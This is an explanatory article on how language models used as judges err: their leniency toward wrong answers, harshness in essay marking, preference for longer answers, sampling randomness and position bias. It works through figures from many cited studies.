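*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) measured leniency on a deliberately easy task. Nine language models answered 400 trivia questions. The judges were 11 language models, which had the accepted answers in their prompts, and two simple text-matching programs. Each judge marked every answer "correct" or "incorrect". In a trial, three people each agreed with their majority verdict about 98.5% of the time, so when a judge disagrees with the human marker, the judge is nearly always wrong.

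Thakur and colleagues model a judge's errors by assuming that, with probability Pc, it applies the marking standard to an answer and gives the right verdict. Otherwise, it marks the answer "correct" with probability P+, regardless of whether the answer is right. The judge is equally likely to accept or reject these remaining answers if P+ is 0.5, and accepts all of them if P+ is 1.

A right answer gets a "correct" verdict if the judge applies the standard, or if it doesn't but says "correct" anyway. A wrong answer gets an "incorrect" verdict if the judge applies the standard, or if it doesn't and happens to say "incorrect". This gives:

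**sensitivity = Pc + (1 − Pc) × P+**

**specificity = Pc + (1 − Pc) × (1 − P+)**

Pc equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so anyone with human verdicts for the same answers can calculate Pc, and then P+, from the judge's errors. The table shows the published estimates for six judges, the sensitivity and specificity they imply, and the share of answers each judge accepted, averaged over the nine models. The human markers accepted 69.8%.

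| Judge | Pc | P+ | Sensitivity | Specificity | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 96% | 74% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 96% | 81% | 72.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 97% | 77% | 74.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 99.7% | 66% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 88% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 91% | 68.6% |

Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4 recognise right answers equally well, but Mistral accepts about one in four wrong answers, Llama 3.1 about one in five and GPT-4 about one in eleven. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Llama 2 70B has the lowest specificity in the table. It also accepted many answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". These models are all obsolete now, but the same calculation works for any judge.

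Mistral's real specificity is probably lower than 74%, because it accepted ten percentage points more answers than the human markers did. Only 30% of the answers were wrong, so it must have accepted at least a third of the wrong ones, even if it accepted every right answer. The published P+ of 0.19 for JudgeLM 7B, a trained judge, also looks mistaken. That value would mean JudgeLM is harsh, but it accepted more answers than the human markers did for eight of the nine models.

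### How leniency shrinks the gap between two systems

Suppose a system gets a share s of its answers right. The judge accepts some of those answers and some of the wrong ones, so the pass rate it reports is s × sensitivity + (1 − s) × (1 − specificity). Substituting the two formulas above gives:

**reported pass rate = Pc × s + (1 − Pc) × P+**

This is the error equation from the first section, with Pc as the slope and (1 − Pc) × P+ as the offset. The offset cancels when two systems are compared, so the reported gap between them is the real gap multiplied by Pc. If one system is right 60% of the time and another 70%, Mistral's estimates predict reported pass rates of 68% and 75%, which reduces the ten-point gap to seven.

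The nine models' results can be used to check the formula. Regressing each judge's pass rates on the human pass rates gives a slope of 0.72 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B, close to their Pc values of 0.70 and 0.77. GPT-4's slope is 0.99, well above its Pc of 0.87. The formula assumes that a judge is equally reliable on every system's answers, which was apparently not true of GPT-4.

Shrinkage doesn't change the order of the systems if it affects them all equally. Mistral's ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, as good as GPT-4's. But these models differed widely in accuracy, from 56% to 91.5%. Two versions of the same product usually differ much less, and a smaller reported gap is harder to tell from chance.

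Subtracting s from the reported pass rate shows when a judge inflates it:

**inflation = (1 − Pc) × (P+ − s)**

A judge overstates a system's pass rate only if the judge's P+ is higher than the share of answers the system gets right. GPT-4's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections roughly cancelled out despite its seemingly lenient P+ of 0.69, because the average system was right 70% of the time. By the same formula, GPT-4 would overstate the pass rate of a system that is right 40% of the time and understate that of a system that is right 95% of the time.

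The judges were more lenient toward some kinds of mistakes than others. Thakur and colleagues sorted one model's wrong answers by type of mistake. GPT-4 rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 34% of the incomplete ones. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 97% and 23%. One question asked for the five Tudor monarchs, and an incomplete answer gave three of them as "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without their numbers. The human markers had instructions to reject such answers, but the standard prompt for the judges doesn't contain that rule, so some of the leniency may come from a looser standard rather than a failure to notice the flaw. Adding the rule and other guidelines to the prompt helped the best judges slightly, but the weaker ones agreed less with the human markers.

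Newer small judges still err towards acceptance. Laddha and colleagues report that wrong acceptances made up 60% to 65% of the errors of their three best judges, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, although every prompt contained the correct answer. Only about a third of the answers were wrong, so these shares understate the imbalance. At Phi-4's overall accuracy, they imply that it accepts about one wrong answer in five but rejects only about one right answer in seventeen. The true imbalance may be smaller, however. The scores on HellaSwag suggest that the program that supplied the verdicts sometimes misread a right answer as wrong, and a judge that correctly accepted such an answer would appear lenient.

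### Why high accuracy can hide leniency

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote comments on the programs, and the same 14 then judged each comment valid or invalid. Human experts checked the comments from six of the models. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

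Only about 7.5% of the checked comments were invalid. At that rate, a judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% would accept 888 of the 925 valid comments in a set of 1,000 and reject 19 of the 75 invalid ones, for an accuracy of 90.7%. Because so few comments are invalid, accepting all of them would score higher, at 92.5%. The judge's rejections are also unreliable, since 37 of the 56 comments it rejects are valid.

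Gemini 2.5 Pro, a flagship model, had the highest specificity of the 14 models, at 53.5%, and the lowest sensitivity, at 83.8%. On the same 1,000 comments its accuracy would be only 81.5%, so a developer who picked a judge by accuracy would reject the one that catches the most bad feedback. Gemini ranks higher on Pc, with 0.37 compared with 0.21 for the judge in the example.

A judge with a Pc of 0.21 greatly understates differences between systems. The experts found 86.5% of GPT-4's comments valid and 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's, but the example judge would report that gap of nearly nine points as less than two.

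Large models share this fault. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, which included the leading models of the time as well as cheap ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary by the Singapore team, adds that a model's rank in public preference votes didn't predict how well it judged.

Leniency also appears where failures are common. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 27 judges that can read images could tell whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer or phone. Human annotators had marked 57% of the 1,019 recorded attempts as failures. The judges accepted failed attempts far more often than they rejected successful ones. On a subset of hard cases, the average judge was right only 52% of the time, and the best was right less than 70% of the time.

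### Specialists' criteria: errors in both directions

In all these tests, the judge decides whether an answer, a comment or a finished task is acceptable as a whole. When judges instead check professional reports against specialists' criteria, they can be too lenient or too strict. Wang and colleagues calculated a signed error for each judge, which is the share of criteria it marked as met minus the share the specialists marked as met. A positive error means the judge was too lenient. The table gives the lowest and highest errors, in percentage points, across the reports of three models.

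| Judge | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | +31.0 | +37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +8.8 | +16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.0 | +6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +6.1 | +11.5 |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | −30.0 | −26.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −14.5 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | +4.6 | +5.5 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | −26.9 | −18.7 |
| GPT-5-nano, low reasoning | +0.6 | +2.4 |

A developer can't predict from a small judge's size whether it will be too lenient or too harsh. Leniency falls with size among the three smallest Llama models, but the 405-billion-parameter Llama is more lenient than the 8-billion one. Nemotron Nano is the same size as its parent model, Llama 3.1 8B, but gives marks 25 to 33 points lower. GPT-5-nano goes from very harsh to almost neutral when it reasons for about 140 tokens instead of 7. The developer therefore has to measure the direction of the error with the same prompt and reasoning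 setting that the product will use.

A judge can have a signed error near zero and still be inaccurate. Llama 3.1 8B misjudges many criteria, but it wrongly accepts about as many as it wrongly rejects, so the errors cancel in the average.

Scores on a scale can make the same judge look both lenient and harsh. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered Zheng and colleagues' 80 two-part questions and scored one another's answers, and their own, from 1 to 10. Qwen 2.5 7B, the only small judge, gave all five models averages between 7.87 and 8.02. It gave its own answers 8.02, although the panel as a whole ranked them last, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 6.09 and 5.99. It also gave 8.02 to Gemini 3 Flash's answers, which the panel ranked first, and this was the lowest score they received from any judge. Qwen may favour its own answers, but mostly it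 barely separates good answers from weak ones, as in the compression described in the previous section.

A judge's severity also varies from one task to another. Gemini 3 Flash gave the highest average of the five judges on these questions, but Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen scored more generously than Gemini on simulated mental-health conversations. Zhu and colleagues have no human scores in this comparison, so it shows only how the judges differ from one another.

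### An audit of severity in essay marking

The most careful measurement of severity comes from Sunkavalli's August 2026 study of essay marking. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and rules of analysis before collecting any data so that the results could not influence the choice of analysis. Twelve models from four providers each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on the five criteria of the national school-leaving exam. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 essays by American students, each already marked by two trained raters.

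On the Brazilian essays, 11 of the 12 judges scored lower on average than the human graders. The table shows seven of them, with each judge's average difference from the human score on the exam's 1,000-point scale and its correlation with the human scores.

| Judge | Difference from human score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | −55 | 0.49 |
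| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The first and last judges are 219 points apart, but their correlations are nearly the same. Price does not predict severity either. Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite are both cheap, but the newer one marks 125 points higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-priced model, marks 133 points lower than the previous version.

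The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from websites where students submit practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual markers. If those markers were generous, the judges are less harsh than they seem. The 219-point spread between judges doesn't depend on the human scores. The American essays have more reliable scores, from trained raters, and every judge scored below those raters on all four sets of essays. The two raters differed by at most 1% of the scale on average, while the judges' averages were 15% to 33% of the scale apart.

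Nova Lite was so harsh that, with a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays would pass on the human score but fail on the model's. Adding a constant to every score would correct much of this, but the constant would have to be estimated from a new sample of human-marked essays for each task. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge on the Brazilian essays, yet on the American ones it marked lower than the raters by an average of 19% of the scale. Rewording the marking guide also changed the judges' ranking by harshness, slightly in Portuguese and considerably in English.

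A constant may not be the right correction anyway. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Random error in the human marks exaggerates this contrast, as it did the compression in Rao and Callison-Burch's study. To remove this effect, Sunkavalli grouped the American essays by one rater's marks and compared the judges with the other rater. All 11 judges were still harsher on better essays in two of the four sets. The third set did not show this pattern, and the fourth, made up of long stories, showed the reverse. This part of the analysis was exploratory, not pre-registered, but the mixed results suggest that people should check for the pattern on their own material instead of assuming it.

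### What makes a judge lenient?

The best-supported explanation is that judges accept what the candidate writes without checking it. Sun and colleagues found that their judges relied more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots, and typically erred by accepting failed attempts that the agent had reported as successful. Laddha and colleagues describe something similar in Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy on a set of altered school arithmetic problems fell from 96.0% to 85.5% when it reasoned before its verdict. The errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer, where the judge followed the student's steps instead of checking the result. This can't be the whole explanation, since the best small judges also err towards acceptance when they give one-word verdicts and are told to look only at the final answer.

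The prompt can also cause leniency. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge on questions about videos, using prompts that included worked examples of verdicts. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than the human consensus. When rejections outnumbered acceptances by the same margin, its rate was within 1.5 points of the consensus. The worked example in Jain and colleagues' prompt shows a comment classified as valid, which may have contributed to the Singapore results. They didn't test a prompt whose example showed a comment classified as invalid.

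Telling small judges how strict to be affects some of them and not others. When Laddha and colleagues told judges to give partial credit and overlook minor errors, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 10.2 points as it began to accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell by 11.9 points when it was told to be strict and reasoned at length, because it rejected correct answers. When Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B answered in one word, their accuracy varied by about half a point or less across all six roles tested.

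A common conjecture is that models judge leniently because training makes them agreeable. Developers tune models on human ratings, people tend to rate agreement highly, and the habit might carry over into judging. However, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no", and it cites work by Braun (2025) in which models leaned towards "no" on questions in English about legal texts. The harsh judges in the essay and report studies also had this kind of training. A direct test would compare one model before and after the training, as Sato and colleagues did for compression, and count how many wrong answers each version accepts.

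The form of the question may matter more, though this too is conjecture. A judge asked whether an answer is correct accepts it if it finds no mistake, while a judge asked whether a report meets a criterion rejects it if it doesn't find the required point. Overlooking things would therefore make a judge lenient on the first question and harsh on the second. That would fit GPT-5-nano, whose harshness on specialists' criteria disappeared once it reasoned a little longer, but not Llama 1B, which accepted far too many of the same criteria. Asking the same judge both "Is this answer correct?" and "Does this answer contain an error?" about the same answers would show how much of its leniency comes from the form of the question.

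## Do small judges prefer longer answers?

Small judges often choose the longer of two answers, as do people and large judges. Some small judges favour length more than people do, and others favour it about as much. How strongly a given judge appears to favour length can change with the language, the task and the way researchers measure it.

### Padded lists and a corrected leaderboard

In an early test in 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. A list of five points became a list of ten that made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

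GPT-4 resisted repetition, but not length in general. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, a version of GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible. Its answers beat its usual ones 22.9% of the time with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one.

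Dubois and colleagues then estimated what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. They fitted this equation to the judge's verdicts:

**chance of winning = logistic(model + weight × length difference + instruction)**

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term represents how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term represents how hard the instruction is for the baseline. The length difference passes through a function that levels off, so each extra word counts for less than the one before. After estimating the terms, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate. For example, if the model term is −0.5, the whole length term is +0.8 and the instruction term is zero, the judge prefers the model's answer 57% of the time, but the corrected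 win rate is 38%.

With the correction, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The rise suggests the judge had given length more weight than users did, although it could be chance (p = 0.07).

The correction did less for some other models. Claude 2.1's win rate varied by 15 points between the concise and detailed instructions before the correction and by 12 points after. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the target length of one Llama 3 8B model's answers still moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. Some of this variation may be justified, because a very short answer can leave out something useful.

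### Longer answers are often better

Length and quality tend to rise together, because a writer who knows more about a question usually has more to say. *JudgmentBench* (2026) contains answers generated at several intended levels of quality. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the comparisons made by human annotators. The annotators' choices matched it in 66.9%.

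The developers tried to separate the two by reversing the lengths. Twelve annotators returned and made 300 judgements comparing the original excellent answers with new, longer versions of the weaker ones. This still did not isolate the effect of length, because the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, and rewriting an answer can change its quality in other ways.

Statistical adjustment has the same difficulty. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on one question set, after adjusting for its author model and its position in the prompt. That may reflect a preference for length, but the longer answer may also have covered more of what a doctor would want to know.

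Removing the influence of length altogether can make a judge worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes work by Bu and colleagues (2025) on reward models, which developers train to score answers. Two methods of weakening the link between length and score lowered the models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer response. This fits Maia Polo and colleagues' view that a preference for length is a bias only when it is stronger than the experts' own.

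### Four measures that can disagree

The simplest measure is the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length. It needs no human labels, but it doesn't account for differences in quality. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) uses an accuracy gap, which is the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. Other researchers subtract the rate at which people choose the longer answer from the rate at which the judge does. Padding tests, like the one with the numbered lists, lengthen an answer without adding content.

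Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of answers and prefer the longer one in 70 and the shorter one in 30. Suppose also that a judge is unaffected by length but gets one pair in five wrong.

| | Experts prefer the longer answer | Experts prefer the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees | 56 | 24 |
| Judge disagrees | 14 | 6 |

The judge's verdicts show a preference for long answers, no preference, or a preference for short ones, depending on the measure. The judge picks the longer answer in 56 + 6 = 62 pairs, so its verdicts correlate positively with length, at 0.24 if all the length differences are the same size. Its accuracy is 80% in both columns, so the accuracy gap is zero. It picks the longer answer in 8 fewer pairs than the experts do, so the judge-minus-human difference is −8 points.

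The accuracy gap gives the right result here, but the judge-minus-human difference is misleading because random errors pull the judge's choices towards an even split. A judge that chose at random would pick the longer answer in about 50 pairs and score about −20, which would wrongly suggest a bias against longer answers.

But the accuracy gap can be misleading too. By the formula in the section on close answers, an uncompressed judge with one point of noise ranks answers correctly 76% of the time when they are one point apart and 64% when they are half a point apart. If longer answers tend to be a full point better when they win, and shorter answers only half a point better, this judge will have an accuracy gap of 12 percentage points even though it doesn't favour length.

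Padding tests avoid both problems, but their results depend on which answer the researchers pad. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) point out that padding may look thorough or long-winded. If a test pads only the worse answer, a judge that dislikes padding will seem unbiased. They therefore pad the worse answer in one test and the better answer in another.

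An apparent preference for length may also be a preference for detail. Zou and colleagues studied judges of answers to questions about images. One question asked for the name of a park, but the name wasn't visible in the picture. One answer said so, and the other gave an invented name and claimed that it was carved on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model correctly found no name in the picture when asked directly. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points higher when the more informative answer was right than when it was wrong. Making the answers equally long reduced this gap only to 45 points.

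### Three results from 2026

Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between an answer's length and the judge's verdict. Among the 21 judges tested on MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini had the highest correlation, 0.0103, and Qwen3 8B had 0.0011. Norman and colleagues conclude that length preference no longer needs to be a main concern with standard pairwise prompts, but they caution that they tested only one prompt and switched off reasoning for several models.

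These correlations are hard to reconcile with other evidence. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports that on the same questions, length correlates strongly with winning for both GPT-4 and human annotators. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with the human choices on 79% to 85% of the pairs without ties. If people's choices follow length and the judges' do not, then for all 21 judges, most of the disagreements must be on pairs where people chose the longer answer. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), by contrast, four judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs they decided, with a correlation of about 0.25.

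The values are also smaller than chance would normally make them. With about 2,400 pairs, a judge that ignored length would typically show a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 in either direction, yet 17 of the 21 values are below 0.005. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that the judges saw every pair in both orders. If the calculation reversed the answers but not their lengths, the two orders would largely cancel out. If the correlations are right, however, they suggest that these judges favour length less than people do.

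In *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (not the paper by Thakur and colleagues with the same main title), Soumik (2026) tested whether judges prefer padded answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, and expanded versions, averaging 178 words, that were meant to add no new facts. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12 and GPT-4o −0.04, while the other three judges favoured the longer version: Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.24, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Llama 3.3 70B +0.44.

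In a second test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. The judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases, so those that resisted padding did not simply favour short answers. This test can't show whether the other judges detected the missing content, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100%.

There is little evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers. Its score of −0.12 means that it chose the shorter version in only six more pairs than the longer one, and the score turned positive under two prompts that were more elaborate. The padding also failed in 16 of the 50 pairs, where the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. Some readers might reasonably prefer a 178-word explanation to a 64-word one, although Soumik counts a tie as the only unbiased verdict.

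*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Both judged each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The annotators favoured the longer answer 60.2% of the time and the judges 64.9%, with ties split between the two answers.

Three large judges took part in all three studies, and GPT-4o-mini in two.

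| Judge | Correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Padding score (Soumik) | Judge minus human, in points (Mikhailov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0103 | not tested | +11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +2.8 |

Claude rejected padding slightly more often than it rewarded it, but among ordinary answers it favoured longer ones more than people did. Gemini usually rewarded padding, but its preference for longer ordinary answers was close to people's. A padding test is therefore a poor predictor of how a judge treats answers whose length differs for ordinary reasons.

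### Size, family or task?

*PRIMEAPE* offers the best evidence on small judges because it includes four of them, along with larger models from the same developer for all but Phi-4-mini. The table gives the judge-minus-human difference in points.

| Judge | Parameters | All seven languages | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | unpublished | +11.3 | +14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | +8.9 | +14.2 | +3.8 |
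| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | +6.2 | +10.4 | −9.8 |
| GPT-5 | unpublished | +3.7 | −4.4 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | +2.2 | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | +1.8 | +10.3 | −14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | −1.9 | +5.0 | −11.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | −2.0 | +0.7 | −11.5 |

Across all seven languages, the three small open judges seem to have almost no length preference, and less than the larger Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. But the small judges also make many more errors, and random errors lower this measure, as in the example with 100 pairs. The effect is largest where people favour length most. In Hindi, people chose the longer answer 77% of the time, so a judge that chose at random would score −27. In English, they did so 54% of the time, and the same judge would score −4. All three small open judges score higher in English than in Hindi, and in English Llama 3.1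 8B matches the 70-billion-parameter version.

Position bias hides length preference in a similar way. Qwen2.5-7B chose the answer in the same position in both orders on about 49% of the pairs. Each of those pairs adds one vote for the longer answer and one for the shorter, regardless of the judge's length preference. If the model favoured the longer answer about 58% of the time overall, it must have favoured it about 66% of the time on the remaining pairs, compared with 60% for people. The same calculation gives about 72% for Qwen2.5-72B, so the difference between the two models shrinks from 11 points to 6. These are rough estimates, since people may also have favoured the longer answer more often on the remaining pairs.

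The small open judges' results are also uncertain because only 63% to 74% of their replies contained a verdict that the researchers' program could read, and the figure was 31% for Qwen2.5-7B in English. GPT-4o-mini gave a readable verdict 99% of the time, so its strong preference for length is much better established than the others' apparent lack of one.

Size therefore predicts length preference poorly. GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini both count as small but are almost 14 points apart in English. *REPA* (2025), a Russian test set, shows a similar difference between two models marketed as light versions. GigaChat Lite chose the longer answer more often than any other judge, up to 57% of the time for one type of error, while T-Lite had one of the lowest rates, at under 40%.

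Model family doesn't reliably predict length preference either. In English, Qwen2.5-72B favours length 14 points more than people do, while the newer Qwen3-32B favours it only 3 points more. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o-mini has the strongest preference for length in the study, while GPT-5 favours length less than people do. Newer models may have improved, but these pairs also differ in size or price tier, and two comparisons are too few to establish a trend.

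The task has a clearer effect. Averaged over the twelve judges, the excess preference for length was 6.5 points on naturalness but 1.4 on relevance. On overall quality, the judges matched people almost exactly when the two answers differed in length by less than a quarter, but chose the longer answer 9.1 points more often than people did when it was at least twice as long. Length preference is therefore most likely to distort a comparison between a terse model and a wordy one, whatever the size of the judge.

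## Why does the same judge give different verdicts on the same answers?

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answers because of random sampling, the order of the answers in the prompt, the wording of the instructions, or a new version of the model. A test for any of these has to change one and keep the rest fixed. Sampling should be tested first because it sets the baseline for the others. If a judge changes 6% of its verdicts when rerun on the same prompts, it will also change about 6% when the two answers are swapped, even if their order has no effect.

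### Random sampling

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then chooses one at random, favoring the more probable ones. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, a setting called temperature controls this choice. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply.

Suppose a judge gives "A" a probability of 55% and "B" 45%. At temperature 1, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5% of the time. With probabilities of 95% and 5%, they will disagree 9.5% of the time. At temperature 0, the judge answers "A" every time in both cases. This makes the verdict repeatable, but the underlying probabilities are unchanged, and the user can no longer see which verdicts were close.

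Small judges' verdicts vary a lot under random sampling. In Girrbach and colleagues' test, when some of them scored the same answer repeatedly, their most frequent score came up less than half the time. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated identical evaluations with two of OpenAI's cheap models. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%.

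Temperature 0 doesn't remove all variation, probably because computers round the results of long sums. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of other requests a server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that verdicts changed even at temperature 0 with a fixed model version, but treats such causes as hypotheses, since customers can't see inside a provider's system. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports the same problem in large models, with frontier judges changing 2% to 9% of their verdicts in tests that repeated the prompt or added a random string to it.

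A judge's repeatability also depends on how people run it. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had judges score 250 summaries for coherence from 1 to 5 and then ran the same prompts again, nearly always at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same score every time, while Qwen3 8B did so only 73% of the time. Yet Qwen3 8B was the most repeatable of 17 judges when Norman and colleagues had it compare pairs of answers. The task and the hosting company both differed, so either could explain the discrepancy. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated 99.8% of its coherence scores when Bellibatlu and colleagues called it directly, but only 68.4% when they ran it through agent software that sent items in batches of fifty and didn't let them set the temperature.

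To measure this variation, a developer can run each prompt several times, making sure the system doesn't return a stored reply. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends at least five runs and two separate figures: the share of items on which the verdict ever changed, and how often it changed on those items. A judge that changes its verdict half the time on 10% of items and one that changes it a tenth of the time on 50% of items both have an overall rate of 5%. In the first case, a person could review the few unstable items. In the second, five runs would reveal only about 40% of the unstable items.

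### The order of the answers

In pairwise judging, the order of the answers can affect the verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* cites two earlier findings that may explain why: language models make the best use of information at the beginning and end of a prompt, and the mechanism they use to draw on earlier text tends to favour the earliest parts. The standard test, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, is to show the judge the same pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

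The flip rate is the share of pairs on which swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the difference between 50% and the share of verdicts, over both orders, that go to the answer shown first. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. It picks whichever answer is shown first on 20 pairs, whichever is shown second on 4, and the same answer in both orders on the other 76. Its flip rate is 24%. The answer shown first gets 40 + 76 = 116 of the 200 verdicts, or 58%, so the position bias is 0.08. If the judge had favored the first position on 12 of the 24 flipped pairs and the second on the other 12, the flip rate would still be 24%, but the position bias would be zero.

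A judge can give the same verdict on every run and still be useless. For example, one that always picks the first answer passes a repeat test, but its verdicts contain no information about the answers. Swapping the order of the answers reverses its preference every time, so its flip rate is 100% and its position bias is 0.5, the highest possible value.

Norman and colleagues found a milder version of this in Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows each judge's agreement with itself across repeated runs at temperature 0, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does. It also shows each judge's position bias on MT-Bench and its flip rates on MT-Bench and *JudgeBench*.

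| Judge | Repeat agreement, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, *JudgeBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.935 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
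| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest position bias of all 21 judges, at 0.002, compared with 0.125 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Size may not be the only reason for the gap, because Pro could reason for up to 128 tokens and Flash could not reason at all. Cheaper models didn't always have more position bias. GPT-5.4-mini had much less than the full-size GPT-5.4, and GPT-4o-mini had about as much as GPT-4o.

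GPT-5.4-mini has low position bias but still changes its verdict on about one pair in seven. Some of those changes are unrelated to order. If its two verdicts are about equally common, a repeat agreement of 0.889 means that two runs of the same prompt differ on roughly 6% of pairs, which is about two-fifths of its flip rate. For Qwen3 8B, the same calculation gives 0.4%, so order causes nearly all of its flips.

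The flip rates are probably more reliable than the position-bias figures. When every verdict names a winner, position bias can't be more than half the flip rate, as the example with 100 pairs shows. Nine of the 17 judges with both figures exceed that limit, and Qwen3 8B's position bias is slightly higher than its whole flip rate. Ties might explain this, because a judge that often declares a tie will name the first answer less than half the time even if it ignores order.

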